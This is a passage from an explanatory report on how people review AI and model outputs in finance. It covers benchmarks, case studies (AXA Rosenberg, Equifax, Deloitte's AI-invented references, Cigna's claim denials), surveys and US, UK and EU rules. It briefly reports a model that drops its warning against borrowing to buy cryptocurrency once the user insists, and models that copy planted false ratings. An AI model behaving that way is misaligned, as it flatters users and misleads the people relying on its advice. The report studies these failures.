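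A perfect score would still leave much of an analyst's judgment untested. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Song and Bai, 2026) scored professionals' financial models of the same company against one another and found a median agreement of only 0.33. Language models were far better at building the spreadsheet than at choosing the company-specific assumptions that determine the valuation. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) instead compares models' signals with later share returns, analysts' forecasts and reported earnings. Such tests are closer to the share-price task on which executives who consulted ChatGPT did worse than those who consulted peers.

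### Errors a reviewer has to find

*BigFinanceBench* includes a question about the software company Dayforce, whose management reported an adjusted operating profit of $410.5 million. That figure left out $90.1 million of software development costs, so an investor who regards those costs as real should use $320.4 million. If a memo used $410.5 million instead, the figure would match the company's filing, and she would find the error only if she knew that the company had excluded those costs.

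| Error | What may show on the page | How to find the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | A sum that doesn't add up, or two values for the same item | Check the period, definition and calculation against the filing |
| Invented source | An incomplete reference or a dead link | Find the document and read the passage |
| Omitted consideration | Usually nothing | Read the original documents and list what matters before reading the memo |
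| Answer that changes with the wording | Nothing in a single answer | Ask again in other words, or change one fact |
| Agreement with the user | The user's opinion, if the reviewer can see the request | Ask again without the opinion, or with the opposite one |

Invented sources have already appeared in published reports, though they are among the easier errors to catch if someone opens every link. In *FrontierFinance*, models that used web addresses from memory instead of searching tried far more addresses that failed. Even when a link works, the document may not support the claim.

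How much a model's answer changes when a question is repeated depends on the task. Answers were steady in Bakshi and colleagues' test, where the models received a short list of facts and only had to return a number. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent people's own requests to GPT-5.2 five times, the recommended share of equities typically varied with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. Converting the same written advice into numbers five times produced a variation of only 1.6 points, so most of the variation came from the advice rather than the conversion.

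Wording can also shift advice in a consistent direction. Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to requests that did not reveal the writer's gender. The female label lowered the recommended share of diversified equities by 0.54 percentage points. Regardless of the label, the recommended share was 0.96 points lower for requests written by women than for those written by men, because women wrote about different things. A client could not detect either effect from her own answer alone.

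Evidence on whether models give in to users is mixed. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) found that contradicting a model during financial tasks reduced its performance only slightly or moderately. But most models failed when the task included information about the user's preferences that conflicted with the correct answer. A firm that tests its model only by contradicting it could therefore miss the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which a user wants to borrow $50,000 to buy cryptocurrency. The model first objects, but after the user insists he has done his research, it drops the warning and suggests lenders. A manager who sees only the final list of lenders would not know that the model had objected. The example doesn't show how common such reversals are.

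### One error at many firms

Professional analysts disagree widely about the same company, so their mistakes partly cancel out across the market. If firms replace those analysts' judgments with advice from language models that tend to agree with one another, mistakes may cancel out less.

The models resemble one another in some ways. Choukhmane and colleagues found much the same pattern of saving and investing with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra as with GPT-5.2. All seven models in Bakshi and colleagues' test raised the recommended stock share by 20 to 29 points for each higher level of risk tolerance. Other results show differences, such as Gemini's greater caution in the comparison with professionals. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Llama each answered an investor questionnaire 100 times, giving similar time horizons but statistically different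 answers about risk. These studies mostly compare broad allocations, so they don't show whether the models would buy the same company's shares. None includes data on what firms actually bought.

Firms that use different models may also receive the same wrong recommendation if the models all read the same broker's report. *Fin-Bias* (2026) replaced the investment ratings in analysts' reports with false ones. On average, models copied the false rating about 30 per cent of the time, with a range of 10 to 60 per cent, and GPT-5 was among those susceptible.

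Suppose ten pension funds each consider buying €5 million of a company's bonds. The company cannot repay a loan due in March, and any fund that notices this will not buy. If each fund's analyst reads the accounts separately and has a 10 per cent chance of missing the loan, one fund buys on average. The chance that five or more buy is about 1 in 600.

Now suppose all ten funds rely on a memo from the same model, which has a 10 per cent chance of leaving out the loan. Each fund faces the same risk as before, and on average one still buys. But there is now a 10 per cent chance that all ten buy and have €50 million at stake in a company that is about to default. If they all discover the problem at once and try to sell, the price will fall further.

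Human review helps each fund more than it helps the group. If each reviewer independently catches 40 per cent of such omissions, a fund's chance of buying falls from 10 to 6 per cent. But when the memo omits the loan, six of the ten funds still buy on average. The chance that at least five buy is about 8 per cent, compared with about 0.015 per cent if each fund had the same 6 per cent risk but erred independently. A fund that tests only its own results would not see this difference.

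### How people judge the advice

People who receive financial advice often can't tell how good it is. In a laboratory study, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), an AI adviser that tailored its advice led to better investment decisions when it had accurate information about the person's preferences, but participants could not tell it apart from one that gave everyone generic advice.

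In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) studied what people rely on when they judge financial advice. They wrote advice on eight personal-finance decisions in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community. For each decision, all three versions gave the same facts, main reasons and recommendation. Some of the 285 American participants saw the correct source label, some saw none and some saw a wrong one.

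The style of the advice affected people's ratings more broadly than the label did. A label naming an expert made the source seem more knowledgeable, but people preferred the expert style even when they saw no labels. Participants who trusted the advice more also said they would be more comfortable following it, though they gave both ratings in the same survey and had no money at stake. In the German savings-bank experiment, by contrast, customers faced real payoffs, and a banker's name made them more likely to follow identical advice.

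Every version recommended the same thing, so the participants can't have preferred the expert style because its recommendation was better. The researchers adapted the expert versions from AI-generated text, not from a planner's writing.

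## Cases in which a wrong output shaped decisions

When a wrong output causes enough trouble, regulators, courts or journalists may reconstruct who saw it and who could have stopped it. US regulators made formal findings about the fund manager AXA Rosenberg and the credit agency Equifax. Both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. Most of what is known about a faulty report by the consulting firm Deloitte comes from letters between the firm and the Australian government. The accusations against the health insurer Cigna are still before a court.

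### A risk model with the wrong units

AXA Rosenberg invested money for institutions such as pension funds, using a computer model in three parts. One part evaluated companies by their earnings and valuation, and another estimated the risks of holding their shares. The third, the optimizer, balanced their results and recommended a portfolio for each client.

In April 2007 the firm introduced a new version of the risk part. According to the *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011) of the SEC, the US securities regulator, two programmers made a mistake in the code that connected it to the optimizer. Some risk figures arrived as percentages and others as decimals, and the optimizer failed to convert the decimals. A risk of 5 per cent that arrives as 0.05 instead of 5 looks a hundred times smaller. The mistake affected risks that many shares have in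 common, such as those tied to a particular industry, so the optimizer did too little to limit how much of a portfolio was in one industry.

The firm's investment advisers used the model as their only tool for choosing investments, and the SEC describes it as working "largely without human interaction", which makes the case a borderline example of advisory AI. The advisers were responsible for the portfolios, but the findings do not mention anyone checking individual recommendations, and any effective review had to examine the model itself.

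The firm tested the new risk model and ran simulations before using it, but neither revealed the mistake, and nobody independent checked the programmers' code. The firm told clients that an investment committee approved changes to the model, but the committee rarely met. Only the co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, and a small group around him had full access to the code, and nobody in the group had compliance duties.

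Clients complained that their portfolios were doing badly and held too much in certain industries. But turbulent markets were another possible cause, which made the real one harder to see. In July 2009 the firm was still telling a client that the markets were to blame, although some of its staff already knew this was wrong.

An employee had found the mistake in June 2009, more than two years after it entered the code, because a newer version of the risk model gave unexpectedly different results from the existing one. He wanted to fix it immediately. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011), which concerns Rosenberg personally, Rosenberg told the staff to keep quiet, leave the mistake until the new version was ready, and not inform the chief investment officer. Yet the firm's policy required staff to tell senior management about any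 breakdown in controls that cost $25,000 or might cost $100,000.

A London team investigating the clients' complaints had nearly found the cause by August, and staff admitted the mistake to the team in early September. Later that month the investment committee approved the correction, though some members didn't know that it fixed a mistake. In October a director asked about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. An employee told the chief executive about the mistake in late November. Clients found out in April 2010, after the regulator had announced an inspection.

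The SEC found that the mistake harmed 608 of 1,421 portfolios and cost clients $216.8 million. Some of that loss came after June 2009, when the firm could have corrected the code. According to the SEC (2011), the firm and its advisers agreed to repay $217 million and pay a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. Stempel (2011), in *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million*, reported a further settlement with investors and a fall in the firm's managed assets from about $70 billion at the end of 2009 to $29 billion in June 2011. Part of that fall came from clients who left because of the mistake.

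Before June 2009, review failed because nobody independent looked at the code. After that, it failed because the person who had found the mistake and explained it to his superiors lacked the authority to correct it. A second reviewer might have found the mistake earlier, but would have done little to get it corrected if he also answered to Rosenberg.

### Three weeks of wrong credit scores

On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. Some calculations then used a fixed date instead of the current one, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025). The affected facts included whether someone had ever been 60 days late with a credit card payment. The bureau's summary, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), attributes the error to "test code" that the company had put into its live system. The error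 lasted until 8 April. By Equifax's own analysis, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low.

The error could reach lenders through the scores Equifax sold them, or through scores that other companies calculated from some of the incorrect data, which Equifax also sold. The lenders then made the decisions. The order does not describe how they reviewed the scores, so it is unclear from the order whether any loan officer suspected a problem.

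A loan officer would have had little reason to suspect an error in a credit score. If the error lowered a score from 612 to 597 at a lender with a cut-off of 600, the applicant would have lost any second review that borderline cases receive. Even an officer who opened the credit file might have found nothing wrong, because the payment history could be correct when the score was miscalculated.

The error would be easier to find in average scores. Suppose a large lender receives 2,000 applications a week, with scores that have a standard deviation of 80 points, and the error lowers a third of them by 15 points. The average falls by 5 points. By chance alone, the weekly average varies by only about 1.8 points (80/√2,000), so someone who tracks it could notice the drop in the first week. With 50 applications a week, the average varies by about 11 points, and the same drop would be too small to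 distinguish from chance.

An applicant who suspected an error could have filed a dispute, but the CFPB found that Equifax reviewed disputes poorly. The company handled about 765,000 a month. In the vast majority, it accepted without review the answer of the lender or other business that had supplied the information, even when the consumer's documents contradicted that answer. Staff never looked at most of the documents that people submitted online, although company policy required them to. These findings concern wrong information in people's files, and someone whose file was correct would have found nothing in it to dispute.

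The order does not explain how Equifax discovered the date error. Bloomberg Law's *Equifax to Pay $15 Million Over Flawed Credit Report Probes* (2025) reports that the settlement ended a long investigation into issues the company began disclosing in 2022. The $15 million penalty covers all the violations, including years of badly handled disputes, so it doesn't measure the harm from the wrong scores. Daily Voice reports a separate $725,000 settlement with New York, whose attorney general had raised the coding error.

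The figure of 600,000 people doesn't measure that harm either. The bureau found only that thousands of consumers "may have been offered less favorable credit terms". Someone whose score fell from 790 to 775 might have received the same loan at the same rate, while someone whose score fell just below a lender's cut-off might have been refused. To count the wrong decisions, investigators would have needed each lender's thresholds and a record of what it offered.

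### Invented references in a government report

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to examine a computer system that helps enforce welfare recipients' obligations. The department agreed to let Deloitte use a language model to analyse the system's code. In a letter to the government's finance department, Deloitte (2025) disclosed that its staff had also used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool at the end of the project to complete and format the references and to shorten a summary of a court case.

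The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that did not exist. Tania Rishniw, a senior official at the employment department, forwarded a journalist's list of them to Deloitte (Rishniw (2025), in *Urgent response requested*). The list included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. The report cited one of them on five pages. It also cited a journal article that nobody could find and gave a real article the wrong title. Paoli (2025) reported that it also contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, and Deloitte later acknowledged errors in the report's summary of the case.

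Anyone who looked up the sources could have seen all of these errors. Deloitte told the finance department in a letter that its staff had learned to compare AI output with source materials, and that reviewers had corrected some of the errors but missed others. But six weeks later its chief executive wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte's *Apology* (2025)). Neither letter gives details of who checked the references or how.

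The error may have survived partly because a reviewer who believes that a tool has only formatted a list of references will probably check the punctuation, not whether the books exist. But Deloitte had also asked the tools to complete the citations, and a language model can fill a gap in a reference with plausible but false details. Repetition may also have helped the error survive. One of the invented books had already appeared in a footnote to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, a shorter statement that Deloitte issued on 18 June. Someone who recognised the title from that document could easily assume that a colleague had checked it.

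A welfare academic, not Deloitte or the department, noticed the errors and contacted the *Australian Financial Review*, which sent its questions on 22 August. Deloitte then wrote that it had told the department the cause of the errors, but Rishniw replied that it had never mentioned generative AI. She asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a political party's account of a Senate hearing, gives the same refund amount and puts the contract at A$440,000, which makes the refund about 22 per cent of the contract's value.

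It is less clear whether the errors changed a decision. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) reports that the department has started on the urgent actions the review identified. Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), the corrected version of the shorter document, maintains that the corrections do not affect the firm's findings. This may be true, since much of the work concerned code and business rules rather than legal scholarship. But if a recommendation stays the same after its supporting references turn out to be invented, a client may reasonably ask what purpose the references served. The department published a further corrected version in February 2026, so Deloitte's first round of corrections had missed something.

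### Denials at the click of a button

Cigna's doctors use a system called PxDx when reviewing claims for medical treatment. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (March 2023) that the doctors rejected claims without opening patients' files. They drew on internal documents and interviews with former executives. "We literally click and submit," a former company doctor told them.

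Patients who sued Cigna allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims at once without meaningful medical review. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) gives the figures their lawsuit cites from the investigation, which found more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022 and an average of 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

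In its reply to the court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits. The company also argued that its doctors control the tool, which would satisfy the insurance plan's requirement that a medical director decide what treatment is medically necessary.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, wrote that Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He allowed the patients to pursue their claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members.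 Courthouse News reports that he dismissed their claims for wrongly denied benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

At that stage a judge asks whether the plaintiffs would have a valid case if their allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish how the doctors worked or that PxDx was wrong about any patient. A doctor who spent an hour on each file might have denied many of the same claims. The legal question is whether a person made the decision. That question also arose when the EU's highest court considered SCHUFA's credit scores, and in both cases the judges looked beyond who formally made the decision.

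The case is at an early stage, so no court has established a loss. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reported that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people. Under the timetable in the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides had until February 2027 to finish their written arguments on that question, and they had asked to extend the schedule.

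### Why the reviewers missed the errors

| Case | Could a reviewer see the error? | Who had the time and authority to stop it? | Path from output to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | Not in the recommendation, though its effect on industry holdings was visible | Senior managers, but Rosenberg kept it from some of them | Risk model, optimizer, investment advisers |
| Equifax | Hardly, in a single score | Equifax's technical staff; unknown for lenders | Equifax, sometimes another scoring company, then lenders |
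| Deloitte | Yes, by looking up the source | Deloitte's reviewers | AI tool, Deloitte's staff, the department |
| Cigna (alleged) | Possibly, by opening the patient's file | Doctors had the authority but spent 1.2 seconds on each claim | PxDx, then a doctor |

More careful reading would have caught the invented books Deloitte cited and, if the allegations are true, might have changed some of Cigna's decisions. It would have done little to help a loan officer who received a wrong Equifax score. The officer needed a second source of information or a colleague monitoring the average score. At AXA Rosenberg, the employee who found the mistake needed a way to report it that did not depend on Rosenberg.

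An output that passes through several people gets several chances of correction only if later recipients can learn something that earlier ones could not. A lender that received a score another company had calculated from Equifax's faulty data was no better able to spot the error than one that bought the score directly. The employment department could have checked Deloitte's references, but it had paid the firm partly to avoid having to, and its officials could reasonably assume that Deloitte had checked them.

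Most of the people who exposed these problems compared the output with something outside the usual review. AXA Rosenberg's employee had a second version of the model, the academic knew the literature on welfare law, and ProPublica's reporters had Cigna's internal documents. These cases don't show how often ordinary review works, because the errors it catches seldom become public.

Published cases don't establish a failure rate. Suppose reviewers encounter 1,000 serious errors in a year and miss ten, two of which lead to investigations. If they had missed 100 and two of those had led to investigations, the public would see the same number of cases. Published cases also overrepresent organisations that answer to regulators or to the public. Deloitte's letters became public through Australia's freedom-of-information law, whereas a private client could have accepted a refund and said nothing.

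Published cases are also a poor guide to whether people rely on advice too much or too little. Nobody investigates a planner who raises a good forecast by 200 jars, even if she does it every month for fifteen years. The cost is spread over many small decisions, and the company may never add it up. When a firm follows a faulty model, one mistake can cause hundreds of similar losses at once, with a clear date and cause, and many clients may complain. Over-reliance would therefore dominate the published cases even if under-reliance cost firms more.

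## What surveys report and what rules require of human review

Surveys, unlike published cases, also cover firms with no known failures. They can show how common a practice is, at least according to the people who run it.

### What financial firms report

For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were 203 fintechs (financial companies built around new technology), 149 traditional institutions such as banks and insurers, 146 vendors that sell AI to them, and 130 central banks and other regulators.

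Of the 352 financial firms, 81 per cent were using AI at some level, though about half of those were only piloting it. The most common use was automating routine processes, at 79 per cent. Uses that feed into loan and risk decisions were less common, with fraud detection at least piloted by 57 per cent of firms, credit risk and underwriting by 54 per cent, and checks on money laundering and customers' identity by 52 per cent. These figures would include a firm whose credit model had only scored old files in a test.

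In 2024, a survey by two UK financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reported that 55 per cent of firms' AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The 2 per cent figure may be out of date. By the time of the later Cambridge survey, 52 per cent of financial firms were at least piloting agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions of their own, and 23 per cent had gone beyond a pilot.

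The Cambridge survey also asked what worried people. The table shows some of the risks they named.

| Risk | Financial firms | AI vendors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or unreliable output | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Loss of human oversight | 55% | 51% | 42% |
| Models that nobody can explain | 37% | 43% | 56% |
| Gaps in governance and control | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Reliance on outside suppliers | 28% | 23% | 43% |

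Firms named the loss of human oversight more often than regulators did, perhaps because they are more worried after watching their own staff work with these systems. But the report describes the answers as respondents' top five risks of each kind, so a regulator who left out human oversight may have ranked weak governance, a closely related concern, higher.

Other answers suggest that many reviewers lack information they could use. Only half of the financial firms used any method for explaining their models' output, and vendors said just over half of their financial clients had little or no expertise in such methods. About two thirds of firms did not monitor their AI for bias. Explanations may not help firms catch more errors, since professional fraud analysts did no better with them than with the score alone.

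Many firms could receive the same wrong advice if they relied on the same model. In the survey, OpenAI supplied models to 76 per cent of the financial firms, Google to 57 per cent and Anthropic to 35 per cent. Firms therefore share suppliers, but these figures do not show whether they use the same model for the same decisions. Most regulators could not find out, because only 18 per cent collected data on firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers.

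Firms and regulators disagreed about who should bear primary responsibility for harm caused by AI. Among regulators, 38 per cent chose the regulated financial firm, but only 18 per cent of firms did. Firms most often said it depends on the case. A bank that expects its vendor to share the blame has less reason to pay for careful review.

### What self-reported oversight cannot show

The 2 per cent figure for fully autonomous AI is a share of uses, not of decisions. Suppose a bank has 50 AI uses. One screens a million card payments a day without human involvement, and people make 200 decisions a day with the help of each of the other 49. The autonomous use is 2 per cent of the bank's AI uses but accounts for 99 per cent of the decisions that involve AI.

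Firms can also use "human in the loop" to describe very different amounts of oversight. *Four arrangements, one name*, a post by the vendor Prove AI, distinguishes four practices that go by the term. A person may approve every action, see only the cases above a threshold, check a sample, or confirm actions after the system has taken them. Prove AI accepts only the first as a human in the loop, but even approving every action can involve almost no review. If the allegations against Cigna are true, a doctor approved every denial but spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

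Respondents to the Cambridge survey were executives, technology leads and officials who knew their organisation's AI strategy. They know what the policy on review requires, but may not know whether analysts follow it, for example on the last few files of the day. Participation was voluntary, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that firms already engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. People who champion AI projects also have reasons to report good financial results, as the Centre warns, and similar reasons to report good oversight.

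In the survey, 55 per cent of financial firms and 76 per cent of large institutions found it difficult to measure the value of their AI. A bank that cannot tell what a system contributes is unlikely to know what its human reviewers contribute. To find out, it would need to measure how often reviewers catch the system's errors and how often they override correct advice. Few firms appear to have published either rate outside research projects.

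### The US guidance on model risk

US bank regulators have long told banks to check their models, which is different from checking each output. From 2011, the main guidance was a letter known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced it with SR 26-2 in April 2026. The OCC's bulletin on the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 bulletin raising concerns about credit scoring.

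The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, which may result from decisions based on their output. Even an accurate model can carry high risk if staff misapply it, for example by using a score designed for salaried employees to assess shopkeepers. The risk also increases when the model is more complex, its data are weaker, or a larger or more important share of the bank's business depends on its output.

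The definition covers financial consequences, whereas the 2011 guidance used the phrase "adverse consequences" without the word "financial". The newer wording therefore fits some errors better than others. If a model wrongly rejects a shopkeeper's loan application, the bank loses the profit on one loan, but the shopkeeper may lose her business. Consumer protection and fair-lending laws still apply to the refusal, but a bank that ranks its models by their risk to the bank may give such errors little attention.

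Both versions of the guidance rely on effective challenge, which is critical analysis of a model by people with the expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. The employee who found the coding mistake at AXA Rosenberg had the expertise but not the standing. A credit committee that signs a file without understanding the grade lacks the expertise to challenge it, even though it has the standing.

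A loan officer who overrides one score does not provide effective challenge, because the model stays the same for the next applicant. Effective challenge can find errors that can't be seen in a single file, such as Equifax's wrong scores. It includes comparing a model's output with later outcomes, although refused loans have none.

Under the new guidance, banks should also consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions, or that depend on one another. If the bakery's bank validated each model separately, it could miss that an error in the credit grade also distorts the interest rate and the loss provision.

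The 2011 guidance included a useful instruction for banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides performed. Under that guidance, frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, were signs that the model might need revision. The 2026 guidance does not mention overrides in its section on ongoing monitoring. Banks can still record the reasons for overrides and their results, but without these records they cannot tell an officer who adds private information from one who changes scores out of habit.

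### What the guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers the model that graded the bakery but not the language model that drafted the credit memo and left out the expiring lease. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance.

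The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to work out many concerns about AI themselves. The regulators could reply that tests designed for models with one numerical output don't work well for written memos. A validator can compare 10,000 predicted default rates with actual defaults, but has no similar way to check 10,000 memos for omissions. That reply explains why the old tests are not enough, but not what a bank should do instead. In April the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

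The guidance, meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, is also non-binding. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A bank that lacks strong effective challenge might therefore hear nothing from its regulator until the weakness has caused serious trouble. But strict rules could lead banks to produce validation reports for harmless models instead of concentrating on the few that matter.

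### Review before action and monitoring during it

The OCC partly filled the gap for generative AI in November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI in ordinary business. The US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean what it previously called artificial intelligence, so the framework also covers modest systems such as drafting assistants.

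In its framework, the OCC (2026) wants banks to base the strength of their controls on what could happen if a system fails or is misused, rather than on how sophisticated the system is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Advisory AI therefore tends to rank as less risky than AI that acts. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the framework's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

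The OCC's framework distinguishes two kinds of human involvement, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it or the system acts on it. A human on the loop actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

The difference affects which mistakes people can prevent. An analyst who approves each payment can stop the first bad one. A colleague who watches a dashboard may notice only after 200 bad payments have gone out, but she can also see a pattern that no single payment reveals. If the bank cannot recover the money, approval in advance is more useful. For small refunds that the bank can correct later, monitoring may be enough. The framework ties the level of involvement to factors such as the consequences of a mistake,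 whether the bank can reverse it, and the number of cases.

Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists what a reviewer may need for oversight to be substantive: expertise, information, capacity, and the authority to reject, change, pause or halt an action. Someone who lacks any one of these will struggle to correct errors:

- A reviewer without expertise would not know that Dayforce's adjusted profit excluded software costs.
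- A fraud analyst whose screen draws on the same faulty data as the model lacks independent information.
- A German bank's customer adviser could not overrule a red light on a mortgage application, even if he had good reason to think it was wrong.
- A doctor who has 1.2 seconds for each claim has no capacity to read the file.

Capacity is the easiest of the four to check before a system goes live. Suppose a bank plans to have a language model draft 400 credit memos a day, and comparing each memo with the underlying documents takes 25 minutes. At six productive hours a day, the bank needs 28 analysts. If it has ten, they have nine minutes per memo, which is too little to review all 400 fully. The bank can hire more analysts, produce fewer memos or decide which ones need a full check.

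Meeting the four needs does not guarantee that people will review well. The merchants who rejected the spare-parts tool's advice knew the trade and had the authority to do so, yet their overrides reduced profit.

The framework is also less strict than some accounts suggest. The National Law Review writes that a reviewer "must have" the four things, while Greenberg Traurig writes that a reviewer "may need" them. Greenberg Traurig's wording fits better, since the framework sets no enforceable standards. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

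The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. Readers can't tell from that statement how long the review took or what it changed, and they have the same problem when a bank reports that people oversee its AI.

### Rules in the UK and the EU

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has a broader statement on model risk, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so an AI-written risk assessment can fall within it. The statement applies only to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, which leaves out many smaller lenders.

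Under SS1/23, banks should also have independent reviewers examine adjustments made to a model's output after it has run, including overrides. A bank that follows this has to treat human corrections as another possible source of error. This fits the evidence that planners' changes made many demand forecasts worse.

The EU's AI Act is binding law and applies to high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance. The Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, and its high-risk list does not cover ordinary demand forecasts or shop prices. The list would cover a credit score for the bakery's owner, but probably not a grade for the company itself.

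Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions, as advisory AI does. Under Article 26, the bank or other organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

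Awareness is a modest defence, since a warning did not stop biased grades from swaying the European bankers and personnel staff. Article 14 also addresses only the risk that people accept bad advice. It protects their power to override the system but does not require anyone to check whether they are rejecting good advice. A lender could therefore comply even if its reviewers wrongly changed more scores than they corrected.

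The oversight duties for credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and postponed the duties for AI built into certain regulated products to 2 August 2028. Evidence on how the credit-scoring duties change review inside banks will therefore not be available for some time.

Banks will have to combine the Act with existing financial rules. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, compared the two in 2025 and found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines. Under Article 26, a bank can meet the Act's duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the internal governance rules that already bind it. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the quality of monitoring will depend on how supervisors apply the older rules.

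### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and those based on the person's explicit consent. In both these cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

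The word "solely" could make the right easy to avoid, since a bank might have an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 applies the same idea, defining a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

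In the SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the court held that people may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result such as a credit profile. An agency that considers these details a trade secret must submit them to a court or authority, which weighs the competing interests.

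The test of whether a lender draws "strongly" on a score gives lenders an incentive to override it. A lender can cite frequent overrides as evidence that it doesn't, but they don't show good judgment. Suppose a score leads to 1,000 refusals, of which 900 are right. If officers reverse 100 at random, they will wrongly approve about 90 applicants and rightly approve about ten. The lender then appears to rely less on the score, but its decisions are worse. A court that wants to know whether review is meaningful would learn more from the officers' reasons than from their override rate.

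Unlike routine checking, review after a complaint lets the applicant supply information the system lacks, which gives the reviewer a specific reason to look again. The German parents on leave, for example, could explain why their income had fallen. But this helps only people who know they can ask for a review, have the energy to do so and can identify what the system missed. Applicants affected by Equifax's coding error would have had no such information to offer.

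The AI Act adds a right that covers cases where a person makes the decision. Under Article 86, someone significantly affected by a decision that an organisation based on the output of certain high-risk systems can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A borrower does not have to show that the bank merely followed the score. To answer her, the bank has to know how the score contributed to the decision, which the usual record of a final decision does not show.

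### Does required oversight legitimise weak systems?

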